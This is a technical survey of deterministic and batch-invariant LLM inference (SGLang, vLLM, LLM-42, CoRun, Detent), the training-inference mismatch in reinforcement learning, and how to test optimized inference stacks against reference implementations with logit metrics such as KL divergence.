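In the announcement's example, two prompts have 6,000 tokens each, the engine processes up to 8,192 tokens per step, and attention uses splits of 2,048 keys. By default, the engine takes the whole first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second split, and a first prompt of a different length would move the cut. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next step.

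The mode also supports random sampling with a seed for each request. It adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, which is mathematically equivalent to sampling from the softmax. The noise comes from a hash of the seed, so the same request gets the same noise in any batch.

LMSYS ran 50 trials with mixed batches of Qwen3-8B requests. In normal mode, one test gave 10 to 18 different outputs, depending on the attention library. The deterministic mode gave only one distinct output in each test. It took 24% to 46% longer (34% on average) with the two faster attention libraries and 45% to 55% longer with Triton attention. At that time, the mode supported only dense models on one or two GPUs.

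The version that Xin and colleagues tested in 2026 no longer had these limits. They ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on four H100s. In each of 26 tests, they ran a request twice, usually changing its batch, its position or how much of its prompt was already cached, and compared the bits of its first 16 log-probabilities. The deterministic mode passed all 26 tests with both models, while ordinary SGLang failed nine with Llama and five with Qwen.

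They also gave Qwen 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of server load. In SGLang's ordinary mode, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. In deterministic mode, no text changed.

This mode still has gaps. Qin and colleagues' bitwise comparisons between prefill and decode, described earlier, mostly failed in this mode when it used Triton attention. Xin and colleagues found that seeded random sampling gave stable outputs if every request in the batch used ordinary sampling. If another request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, the output changed in all 20 tests. Users who need repeatable samples therefore have reason to avoid mixing sampling methods in one batch.

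### vLLM's batch-invariant mode

vLLM also has a built-in batch-invariant mode. In version 0.26.0, according to Xin and colleagues, it uses Triton kernels for matrix multiplication, attention without splits, an all-reduce with a fixed tree and one setting for the expert kernel. It passed all their applicable tests with the same two models on four H100s. Zhao and colleagues also ran the mode in version 0.25.0 with three larger mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3. The mode therefore works beyond small dense models. It does not make different GPU counts agree, because each GPU still adds its own share of a sum first.

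The mode's main weakness is speed. In one measurement by Zhao and colleagues, a decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and matrix multiplication caused most of the increase. Xin and colleagues found that the time per output token was 2.8 to 10.3 times that of ordinary vLLM, depending on the model and workload. For SGLang's mode, the range was 1.6 to 6.3. Part of the difference is probably because SGLang uses DeepSeek's matrix library, DeepGEMM, while vLLM's mode uses Triton.

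### Verifying tokens afterwards

LLM-42, a system Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, keeps the ordinary kernels and corrects their output. It generates tokens in batches of varying size, then checks them in a second pass with a fixed shape.

Suppose the prefill has produced token 0 and the engine has generated tokens 1, 2 and 3. The verification pass takes tokens 0 to 3 as input and computes its own tokens 1 to 4. If its tokens 1 to 3 match the generated ones, the engine accepts all four. If only token 1 matches, the engine keeps it, replaces token 2 with the one from the verification pass, discards token 3 and continues from the new token 2. Every pass yields at least one new token, so generation cannot get stuck.

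Matching tokens can still have slightly different keys and values, which could affect later tokens, so the engine overwrites these keys and values with those from the verification pass. After a correction, a token may be at a different position in the next verification window than it would have been in another run. This doesn't affect the results because most kernels are position-invariant, and Gond and colleagues chose special settings for the exceptions. They also keep the prompts of deterministic requests out of arbitrary batches.

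Small windows use the GPU poorly, but an error early in a large window wastes more work. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the engine recomputed 7% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore verifies small windows from several requests together, such as eight windows of 32 tokens.

Only requests that need repeatable output go through verification. With 12 requests arriving per second and 2% of them verified, median latency rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. The method becomes less attractive as this share grows, and its appeal also depends on the model. Using 64-token windows, Zhao and colleagues found that verification rejected 18% of generated tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that rounding errors in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, change which experts process a token, although they did not test this directly.

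### Keeping the batch shape constant

Zhao and colleagues designed CoRun for workloads that need every request to be deterministic. It processes each prompt by itself, so other requests cannot affect the shape. In decode it always uses a batch of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This is enough to make the standard matrix and normalization kernels deterministic, because they are position-invariant. CoRun also turns off split-KV during decode, uses an all-reduce with a fixed tree, and ties each random number generator to its request.

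A proof by induction shows that a request's output cannot depend on the other requests in its batch. After prefill, the request's state is the same in any two runs. If the state is the same before a decode step, the constant shape and the position-invariant kernels give the same logits, and the same random number then selects the same token. The proof assumes that the kernels have the properties listed for them, which needs to be tested.

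The test used vLLM's own program for checking batch invariance, which runs 32 prompts separately and then together, and compares the tokens and their log-probabilities. All 32 matched exactly for each of the three large models. The program generates at most eight tokens per prompt, far fewer than the 102 tokens that the Feynman answers had in common, but comparing log-probabilities can reveal a numerical difference long before it changes a token.

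CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. That mode is slow, so ordinary vLLM is a more informative baseline. On a set of 300 requests modelled on real traffic, CoRun reached 83% of ordinary vLLM's peak decode speed, but it spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts one by one. Ordinary vLLM finished the whole job in 37 seconds, and its batch-invariant mode took 124 seconds. Padding is also wasteful when traffic is light. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode if the padded batch was larger than 64.

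### Different kernels with the same order

Batch-invariant inference can use more than one kernel, as long as they all add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek (2026) uses two attention kernels for decode in its DeepSeek-V4 models. The first handles each sequence on a single processor, which is efficient while all processors are busy, but the sequences in the last group may be too few to fill the GPU. With 140 sequences and 132 processors, for example, the last eight sequences leave 124 processors idle. The second kernel spreads each of these remaining sequences over several processors, which exchange data quickly and add the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

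DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure with the claim. It also replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM and gave up split-K in most cases, and reports that further optimizations made up for the loss in most major scenarios. Tests by Xin and colleagues partly support this. When they added DeepGEMM and their own all-reduce kernels to ordinary SGLang, GPU time per output token rose by only 0.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B.

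Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, keeps fast kernels and makes the engine choose among them independently of the batch. It rewrites the engine's rules for choosing kernels as a small program, traces which choices depend on the batch, and replaces as few values as possible with constants to remove that dependence. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the program contains 8,076 values, but fixing three of them is enough. In the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 settings would otherwise depend on the batch, and 14 of them are fixed by making one value constant, the row to use in the table of tuned settings.

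Detent still needs invariant kernels to choose from. It rebuilds FlashAttention-3 to use fixed-size splits, as Thinking Machines Lab had proposed, and adds its own all-reduce. Tuning the constants for each type of traffic took 10 to 19 minutes per workload. Detent passed the same invariance tests as the two engines' deterministic modes. Its time per output token, averaged over the loads in each workload, was 4% to 17% higher than that of the ordinary engines.

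This speed depends on how the constants are tuned. Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long to process long documents with constants chosen for chat traffic as with the best ones. A server whose traffic changes would need new constants, and changing them can change the output.

| System | What stays constant | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based kernels | Addition tree within and across GPUs | 22% to 63% more latency (Zhang and colleagues) |
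| SGLang's deterministic mode | One kernel per operation | 24% to 55% more time on one GPU (LMSYS); 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token on several (Xin and colleagues) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One kernel per operation | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token (Xin and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | Shape of the verification pass | 3% more median latency if 2% of requests use it (Gond and colleagues) |
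| DeepSeek-V4 | Order shared by two attention kernels | "Negligible" (DeepSeek) |
| CoRun | Shape of every decode batch | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's mode (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Detent | Choice of kernels and settings | 4% to 17% more time per token (Xin and colleagues) |

The teams used different models, GPUs and workloads, so small differences between these figures mean little. All the systems remove the effect of the batch within their stated limits, but only the tree-based kernels are designed to give the same result on different numbers of GPUs.

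### The dispute over cost

Gond and colleagues object to batch-invariant kernels because one request can slow down all the others. In their experiment, ordinary SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415. LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second in the same situation.

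A batch of eleven is an unfavourable case, because batch-invariant matrix kernels lose the most speed when batches are small. In Gond and colleagues' tests with 4,096 requests, SGLang's deterministic mode lost 24% to 36% of its throughput. Xin and colleagues later found that this mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the newer version of SGLang they used as in the version that LLM-42 was built on.

They also moved LLM-42 to the newer version and compared it with Detent, using Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. Detent made every request deterministic, with a median latency 3.5% to 5.1% above ordinary SGLang. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent even when only 2% of requests were deterministic, much more than the 3% overhead that Gond and colleagues measured. The adapted version was within 1.1% of the original's speed in online tests, so a faulty adaptation probably doesn't explain the gap. Verification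 may take up a larger share of the time when the rest of the engine is faster. LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster than Detent when the requests were long documents, the engine had all of them from the start, and at most 20% were deterministic.

Some of Detent's largest advantages over the built-in modes also need qualification, because they come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower engine could finish them. The queue and the measured latency then keep growing. At loads that each engine could sustain, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases that Xin and colleagues report.

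The large slowdowns therefore seem to come mostly from particular kernels and settings rather than from batch invariance itself. Gond and colleagues are still right that invariant kernels slow every request in the batch, but a 5% overhead would matter much less than a 50% one. The best measurements of near-normal speed come from Detent's own developers, and independent tests would make them more convincing. For a researcher who runs a few thousand prompts overnight, even the 62% overhead in Thinking Machines Lab's first demonstration may be acceptable.

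### Batch invariance as an acceptance test

Bao, Wang and Chen found that the usual accuracy test for AI-written kernels does not detect when a kernel's output depends on batch size. A direct test runs the same input alone and in batches of several sizes, then compares the outputs for that input bit for bit.

A test can miss differences if it compares the wrong batch sizes. For the split-KV kernel from their study, a test that compared only batches of 66 and 128 would find no difference in long contexts, because both use one split, whereas a batch of 16 uses five. Testers who can read the code should choose sizes on both sides of each point where the kernel changes its method. Others need to test many sizes, including a batch of one.

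### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Fixing the order of additions makes an engine repeat the same rounding error every time, but it doesn't make the sum more accurate. Two batch-invariant engines can therefore give different results. In the GSM8K tests, other requests in the batch didn't affect the output of either Detent or SGLang's deterministic mode, but the two used different kernels and could produce different text. Their accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Even Detent's text could change when its developers tuned it for a different load, because one set of constants split the keys and another did not.

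The guarantees also hold only for a particular configuration. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs. After a software update, an invariant engine's outputs may no longer match saved ones, even if nothing is wrong with either version.

The invariance tests compare an engine only with itself, so they cannot detect an error such as a wrong normalization constant. A benchmark score might reveal a serious mistake, but a small one can change the score by less than its uncertainty, which is about a percentage point. Finding a small mistake requires comparing the engine with a separate implementation.

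Repeated runs on an invariant engine always agree, so they can't be used to estimate the size of its rounding error. To estimate that error, a researcher has to change the arithmetic, for instance by switching off the invariant kernels and varying the batch size, or by running the same tokens in fp32.

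## Comparing two engines that hold the same weights

Reinforcement learning provides the largest numerical comparisons between separate implementations of a model. A fast inference engine such as vLLM generates answers to prompts, and a program rewards the correct ones. A training engine, often built on Hugging Face's Transformers, then recomputes the probability of every token in each answer and uses these probabilities to adjust the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. If both engines hold the same weights, their probabilities should be equal, and the difference between them is known as the training-inference mismatch. Each batch of answers is in effect a teacher-forced test on up to millions of tokens.

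Some apparent mismatches come from sampling settings or tokenization rather than arithmetic. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) give two examples in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the inference engine samples with top-p, the probabilities it reports may differ from the ones it used to draw the tokens. If it passes its output to the training engine as text, the training engine may split that text into different tokens. Turning off top-p and passing token IDs between the engines avoids both problems.

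### The size of the gap

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) traces a sentence that Qwen3-8B generated in bf16 with greedy decoding. The inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training engine gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by a blank line. This leaves at most 44% for "that", so the difference between the two tokens' logits differed by at least 0.25 between the engines. The engines agreed closely at most other positions in the sentence.

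The same pattern appeared when Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B. The average difference in log-probability between the two engines was small in every batch, but the largest difference came close to 1.0 in some batches, which means one engine gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Averages are easier to compare between studies. If the inference engine gives a sampled token the probability q and the training engine gives it p, the mean of log q − log p over many tokens estimates the KL divergence per token. Thinking Machines Lab measured about 0.001 nats between its sampler and its trainer. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) reports 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats between vLLM and Transformers for three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues found less than 0.001 nats for two small Qwen3 models. All these models are dense, and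 the figures from the last two studies are for bf16. When Li and colleagues switched the sampler to fp8, an 8-bit format, the estimated divergence rose to about 0.02 nats.

By the earlier approximation, a per-token KL divergence of 0.00065 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.036 in the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. This is small for one token, but the KL divergence adds up over an answer, reaching about 3.25 nats after 5,000 tokens. At that length, the training engine typically gives the whole answer about one twenty-sixth of the probability that the inference engine does.

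The size of the gap also depends on how predictable the text is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this effect from the disagreement itself by using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the two engines' log-odds for a token differ by ε, then

p/q = p + (1 − p) · e^ε.

With ε = 0.3, the ratio is 1.17 for a token with p = 0.5 but 1.0003 for one with p = 0.999. In a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of ε varied by less than a factor of two between uncertain and nearly certain tokens, while the typical difference in log-probability varied by a factor of about 300,000. A test on highly predictable text can therefore make two engines look much closer than they are, so log-odds are better for comparing results across texts.

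### Projections, attention and expert routing

Ke and colleagues divide the causes of numerical differences into number formats and conversions, kernels, and reduction order. Two engines that both run "in bf16" may still use different formats for the KV cache or intermediate results.

The engines also organize their matrix multiplications differently. vLLM computes an attention block's queries, keys and values from their shared input in one multiplication with a wide matrix, while Transformers may use three separate multiplications. The feed-forward block's two input multiplications can differ in the same way. The library may use a different kernel for the wider matrix. The attention kernels often differ as well. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, vLLM used FlashAttention and Transformers used PyTorch's scaled dot product attention.

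Even with the same kernels, vLLM and the training engine can add numbers in different orders, because vLLM generates one token at a time in changing batches while the training engine processes whole answers at once. Batch-invariant kernels remove only this cause. To remove the others too, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine that shares its model code and batch-invariant kernels with the training engine. The two sets of log-probabilities then match bit for bit, so the whole gap comes from differences in implementation, although this experiment does not show how much each difference contributes.

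Expert routing can make the gap much larger. Yu and colleagues compared vLLM with Transformers, both in bf16 and with vLLM's compilation turned off, on a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. At 6,000 positions per model, they matched the most likely tokens in the two engines and compared their log-probabilities:

| | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (dense) | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
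| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Differences larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.9% |
| Differences larger than 1 | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| Largest difference | 1.0 | 10.5 |

In the mixture-of-experts model, the engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. They agreed in every layer at 8% of positions. The standard deviation was 0.24 at those positions and 0.46 at positions where the engines disagreed in at least seven layers.

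Routing disagreement at the current token cannot explain the whole gap, since 0.24 is still three times the dense model's figure. Earlier tokens may have gone to different experts and affected later ones through attention. Yu and colleagues therefore call routing a major amplifier of the gap but not its only source. The two models also differ in size. A cleaner test would make both engines use the same experts and measure how much of the gap remains.

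### Where the engines round

Ke and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B four times, once for each combination of compilation on or off in the trainer and in vLLM. Training was stable when both engines used compilation or neither did, and it collapsed when only one did. Agreement between the engines mattered more for stability than the precision of either, since turning off compilation in vLLM stabilized training with an uncompiled trainer, even though uncompiled code usually rounds more often.

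By inspecting vLLM's compiled and uncompiled code for Qwen models, Ke and colleagues found three places where fusion removes a rounding step:

- Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key. Each new entry has the form x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ. Fused code rounds only the final result, while separate operations also round the two products. In Qwen3, the affected stretch includes a normalization of the queries and keys just before the rotation.
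- SwiGLU, the gating step in the feed-forward block, applies a smooth function called SiLU to one vector and multiplies the result by another vector. Separate operations round the output of SiLU before the multiplication.
- Fused code also skips the rounding of the residual sum before RMSNorm, as in the earlier example of fusion.

They then changed the Transformers code to keep these intermediate results in fp32 and round only each step's output to bf16. vLLM, the matrix multiplications and the attention kernels stayed the same. To measure the effect, they had vLLM answer 512 prompts once and recomputed the probabilities of those answers with every combination of the three changes. The KL divergence per token, in units of 0.0001 nats, was:

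| Steps aligned with vLLM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| Residual sum and RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |
| Reduction with all three | 25.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |

Between 75% and 91% of the gap remained, so most of it must come from other differences, such as the matrix and attention kernels. RoPE accounted for most of the reduction in all three models.

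Some of the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance. A KL divergence of D implies a variance of about 2D in the log-probability differences. If tokens are independent, the standard errors for these tests, which used 2.9, 2.6 and 0.5 million tokens, are roughly 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 in the table's units. The reduction of 1.67 for the DeepSeek model is far larger than these errors, but the reduction of 0.47 for Qwen3-8B-Base is not. The increases after aligning SwiGLU alone are no larger than about one standard error. Because every row uses the same answers, comparisons between rows may be somewhat more precise than these estimates suggest.

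The effect on training was much clearer. Ke and colleagues trained four Qwen-family models, and with the unmodified bf16 setup, training collapsed for all four. Aligning all three steps prevented the collapse. Aligning RoPE alone added only 1% to 2% to the trainer's computing time and also prevented the collapse, even though it had closed just 3.4% of the gap for Qwen3-1.7B. A small average difference can therefore greatly affect training if it occurs in a sensitive part of the computation.

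Ke and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not established it. They found that rounding errors at these three steps are less random than elsewhere. The outputs of matrix multiplications are spread almost evenly across the gaps between neighbouring bf16 numbers, while residual sums, and to a lesser extent the RoPE products and SiLU outputs, cluster at certain positions in those gaps. Unevenness alone does not explain the result, because the residual sums were the most uneven but aligning RoPE had the largest effect. The study covers only Qwen-family models trained on mathematics problems, and other architectures may have different sensitive steps.

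### Switching to fp16

A finer number format should shrink the gap even if the engines still round in different places. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics competition problems. The log ratio of the probabilities that the two engines gave to whole answers was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16.

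This is roughly what theory predicts. Rounding steps in fp16 are one eighth as large as in bf16, so random differences should shrink by a factor of 8. The average drift over an answer is the sum of the KL divergences, which depend on the square of the error, so it should shrink by a factor of 64. A measure that includes both should shrink by a factor between 8 and 64.

Qi and colleagues also trained the model on problems it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time. With a standard algorithm in bf16, accuracy on these problems peaked at 73% with one training framework and 84% with another, then collapsed. With fp16 in both engines, accuracy reached about 99%. Training in bf16 was also stable if the inference engine used fp32, but inference then took nearly three times as long. Before training, the model's benchmark scores were similar in all three formats, so fp16 did not help by making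 the original model better at mathematics.

Qi and colleagues conclude that bf16 is the root cause of the mismatch. Their results show that bf16 makes the mismatch much larger, but not where the rounding differences arise, because a finer format shrinks the differences from every source. Coarse rounding creates a gap between two engines only if their calculations differ in some way. Later results also contradict the strongest version of the claim. Ke and colleagues kept bf16 and got stable training by matching the execution modes or the rounding steps. They also reduced the gap to zero with shared model code and batch-invariant kernels.

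More recent papers treat fp16 as one remedy among several. Yu and colleagues list it alongside making both engines use the same experts, and Zhong and colleagues cite a second team that found it helpful. Its main risk is overflow, which made Khatri's fp16 runs of Gemma-3-4B useless. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow may affect very large models.

### Numerical gaps and stale weights

Researchers disagree about how much of the instability comes from numerical gaps alone. Many training systems save time by letting the inference engine generate answers with old weights while the trainer updates its own, so the two engines' probabilities also differ because their weights differ.

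Zhong and colleagues argue that numerical gaps are enough to cause a collapse. They used REINFORCE, a training algorithm that makes only one update per batch of answers, so the sampler's weights were always current. With vLLM as the sampler, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With VeXact, it rose to 0.534. VeXact also did better in runs that used a different algorithm on smaller models. Those runs included a Llama model and two more random seeds. The October 2026 experiments by Ke and colleagues support this view. Their Qwen3 runs also made one update per batch, and changing only where the trainer rounded prevented a collapse.

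Two other studies emphasize the difference between numerical gaps and stale weights. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, September 2026) proposed a correction for the mismatch. According to Li and colleagues, the correction worked best with a low-precision sampler but fell behind other methods when the sampler's weights were old. PPO, a common algorithm that limits the size of each update, coped with old weights but collapsed with a low-precision sampler.

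In October, Li and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating a third probability, using the trainer's arithmetic and the sampler's old weights:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

The first bracket is the effect of stale weights, and the second is the numerical gap. Over 40 training steps, the numerical gap of an fp8 sampler stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the effect of stale weights grew about a hundredfold. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to a feedback loop in which biased updates move the trainer further from the sampler, which biases the next updates more. They argue that the numerical gap has no such feedback loop.

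Without any correction, Qwen3-0.6B finished training with 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles when the sampler used bf16 and up-to-date weights. Accuracy was 26.4% with an fp8 sampler and 0.2% with a bf16 sampler that kept its initial weights throughout. A numerical gap alone therefore reduced accuracy, but stale weights reduced it far more in the same number of steps.

These results are compatible with those of Zhong and colleagues. Li and colleagues used the up-to-date bf16 sampler as their stable baseline, but 40 steps are too few to reveal a decline like the one that began after step 280. The numerical gap may also change in longer runs. Ke and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both saw it grow in runs that collapsed, even when they compared the engines with the same weights, so a gap measured on the original model may underestimate the gap in a fine-tuned version. The evidence therefore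 supports the claim that an ordinary bf16 gap can cause a collapse on its own, at least in long runs on mathematics problems.

### Moving activations between engines

Interpretability researchers face the same mismatch when they capture activations in a fast engine and analyse or replay them in a plain one. When both stacks are deterministic, the same prompt in the same configuration gives the same difference every time. Repeated runs in one engine therefore do not reveal the difference, and averaging them does not reduce it.

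A systematic gap can raise some results and lower others. The log-probability differences that Yu and colleagues measured had a median of zero, and their means were less than 2% of their standard deviations. Such errors partly cancel when averaged over many different prompts, but remain in the result for any single prompt.

A small effect can even change direction between engines. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each weight update moved the log-probabilities of earlier tokens in the intended direction. When Qwen3-1.7B trained with separate engines, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens from the first ten steps moved the wrong way, compared with none when it trained with VeXact.

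All these studies compare output probabilities, so they do not show how much the activations differ at a particular layer. A researcher who wants to move activations between engines has to measure that difference at the relevant layer and token positions.

Making the plain code imitate the fast engine can reduce the gap. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes this approach for fine-tuning. Its developers compare the training and serving forward passes operation by operation. For each mismatch, they add a switch to the training code that reproduces the serving engine's behaviour, and check it against the engine's kernels on real weights. The switches are specific to one deployment, because another engine can load the same stored weights and still calculate differently. A researcher who changes engines, or upgrades to a version with different kernels, would need to repeat the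 comparison.

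## Testing an optimized stack against an eager reference

A poor choice of text, metric or tolerance can make a reference-equivalence test miss a real error or reject a correct stack.

### Choosing the inputs

Both stacks should receive the same token IDs, because a tokenizer mismatch can look like a numerical error. AWS Neuron's *Debugging accuracy issues*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, therefore puts the tokenizer first on its checklist, ahead of the weights. Modular's *Logit comparison* includes a script that tests models in Modular's inference engine, MAX. The script gives both stacks the prompt as text, so users should first check that the token IDs match.

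With teacher forcing, one of the stacks often has to generate the text that both score. In Modular's script, the engine under test picks each token and a PyTorch reference scores the same sequence. In AWS Neuron's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design*, an fp32 reference picks the tokens. If a test checks only the probabilities of the tokens in the text, using text from the engine under test can hide errors, because an engine that wrongly gives a token almost no probability will almost never write it. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide to adding models to the reinforcement-learning library NeMo RL, recommends scoring text from both engines for a stricter check, though NVIDIA's own tests use only text from the inference engine.

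The test text should include passages where the model is uncertain, because two stacks look closer on predictable text. The text's length and topic also affect the comparison. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench reports higher KL divergences for compressed models on real-world inputs of up to 30,000 tokens than on the usual Wikipedia passages of about 2,000 tokens. A limit chosen using one collection of texts may therefore not suit another.

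For the first run, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends fp32, eager attention in both stacks, no dropout (the random removal of activations during training) and a single token. With one token, standard attention has only one score to put through the softmax and always gives it a weight of one. The queries, the keys and the position encoding then have no effect on the output, so a failure must come from somewhere else. Most bugs in TransformerLens's model adapters already show up at this stage. Each later run brings in more of the stack:

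| Run | Parts that it newly tests |
|---|---|
| One token | Embeddings, values, feed-forward blocks, normalization, output matrix |
| 5 to 10 tokens | Queries, keys, position encoding, attention mask |
| Thousands of tokens | Long-range position scaling, limited attention windows, chunked prefill |
| A batch of prompts with different lengths | Padding and the separation of requests |
| Token-by-token generation | Decode kernels and the KV cache |
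| A second request with the same beginning | Prefix caching |

NVIDIA recommends testing at lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, with about ten repeats. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a stack can look batch-invariant at one length and not at another, so it is necessary to test several lengths.

Prefill and decode need separate tests. To test prefill, the engine scores a fixed text as a prompt. To test decode, the engine generates tokens one at a time and records their log-probabilities. The reference then scores the finished text in one pass. NVIDIA also has a script that compares an engine's decode and prefill results for the same text. The position of the first failure helps locate the cause. The logits for the first generated token come from prefill, so AWS Neuron treats an error there as a prefill bug. If the first token is right but later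 ones are wrong, the likely cause is the decode kernels or the KV cache.

### What each metric misses

Let z be the reference's logits at one position, z′ the tested stack's logits, and p and p′ the corresponding probabilities. The common metrics are:

- the largest absolute difference, max |z′_k − z_k|
- the mean absolute difference, the average of |z′_k − z_k| over the vocabulary
- the relative error, |z′_k − z_k| / |z_k|
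- the cosine distance, 1 − z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), which is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction
- top-token agreement, the share of positions where both stacks rank the same token first
- the KL divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k / p′_k).

These metrics can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the reference gives two of them logits of 20 and 18 and all the others −2. Three possible errors then have these effects:

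| Error in the tested stack | Largest difference | Mean difference | Cosine distance | Same top token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top logit falls from 20 to 17 | 3 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | no | 0.83 |
| All logits rise by 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.99 | yes | 0 |
| The 99,998 low logits change by 0.5, half up and half down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | yes | 0.000003 |

Modular suggests limits of 0.001 for the cosine distance and 0.01 for the largest KL divergence. The first error passes the cosine test with a distance about 90 times below the limit, but its KL divergence is 83 times the limit. The error changes only one of 100,000 entries, so the vector's direction barely changes, but that entry held 88% of the probability. The other two errors fail the cosine test but have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

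TransformerLens has an option that produces a shift like the one in the second row. It centres the output weights, which changes every logit at a position by the same amount. Comparing log-probabilities, or subtracting the mean logit from each vector before comparing, removes this harmless difference.

Relative error gives too much weight to logits near zero. An error of 0.02 in a logit of 0.01 is 200%, even if the token has almost no chance of being chosen. Relative error also understates errors when the logits share a large offset. In Pythia-70M, where the median logit was 1,061, an error of 4 is less than 0.4% but more than five times the usual gap between the top two tokens.

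Top-token agreement is easy to interpret, but two stacks can disagree on a near-tie without any bug. AWS Neuron plots the gap between the top two logits, so testers can recognize near-ties by comparing the gap with one rounding step. Agreement also misses every error that keeps the tokens in the same order. For example, some Gemma models pass their logits through a softcap, a smooth function that limits them to a fixed range. A stack that leaves out the final softcap gives different probabilities but the same ranking, and therefore the same greedy text.

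This gap affects vLLM's own correctness tests. vLLM's *Unit Testing* describes a strict test, which requires the same text as Transformers, and a looser one, which requires each stack's output to be among the other's most likely tokens. In exact arithmetic, an implementation that omitted the softcap would pass both. The tests are also optional, since a developer who adds a model to vLLM only has to show that it loads with dummy weights.

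### KL divergence in practice

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the errors are large. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10^-10 and the tested stack gives it 1%, reducing the other tokens' probabilities proportionally. The KL divergence is 0.01 nats when weighted by the reference's probabilities and 0.17 when weighted by the tested stack's. Modular uses the reference's probabilities, which makes the test sensitive to likely tokens that get too little probability from the engine, but less sensitive to unlikely tokens that get too much. For errors as small as ordinary rounding, the two directions give nearly the same result.

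The average can also hide a few bad positions. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation of a measuring tool in the llama.cpp inference engine, gives a detailed comparison of Llama 3 8B in bf16 and fp16 on a CPU. Judging by the stated uncertainty, it covers roughly 150,000 positions:

| Statistic | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.000013 |
| Mean | 0.000025 |
| 99th percentile | 0.00022 |
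| 99.9th percentile | 0.0008 |
| Maximum | 0.012 |

The top token was the same at 99.74% of positions, but the maximum KL divergence exceeds Modular's limit of 0.01. Modular's sample test uses three prompts with five positions each, and its largest KL divergence is 0.002. The maximum tends to rise with the number of positions tested, so a limit on it is meaningful only for a stated number of positions. A limit on the 99.9th percentile is easier to apply to tests of different sizes.

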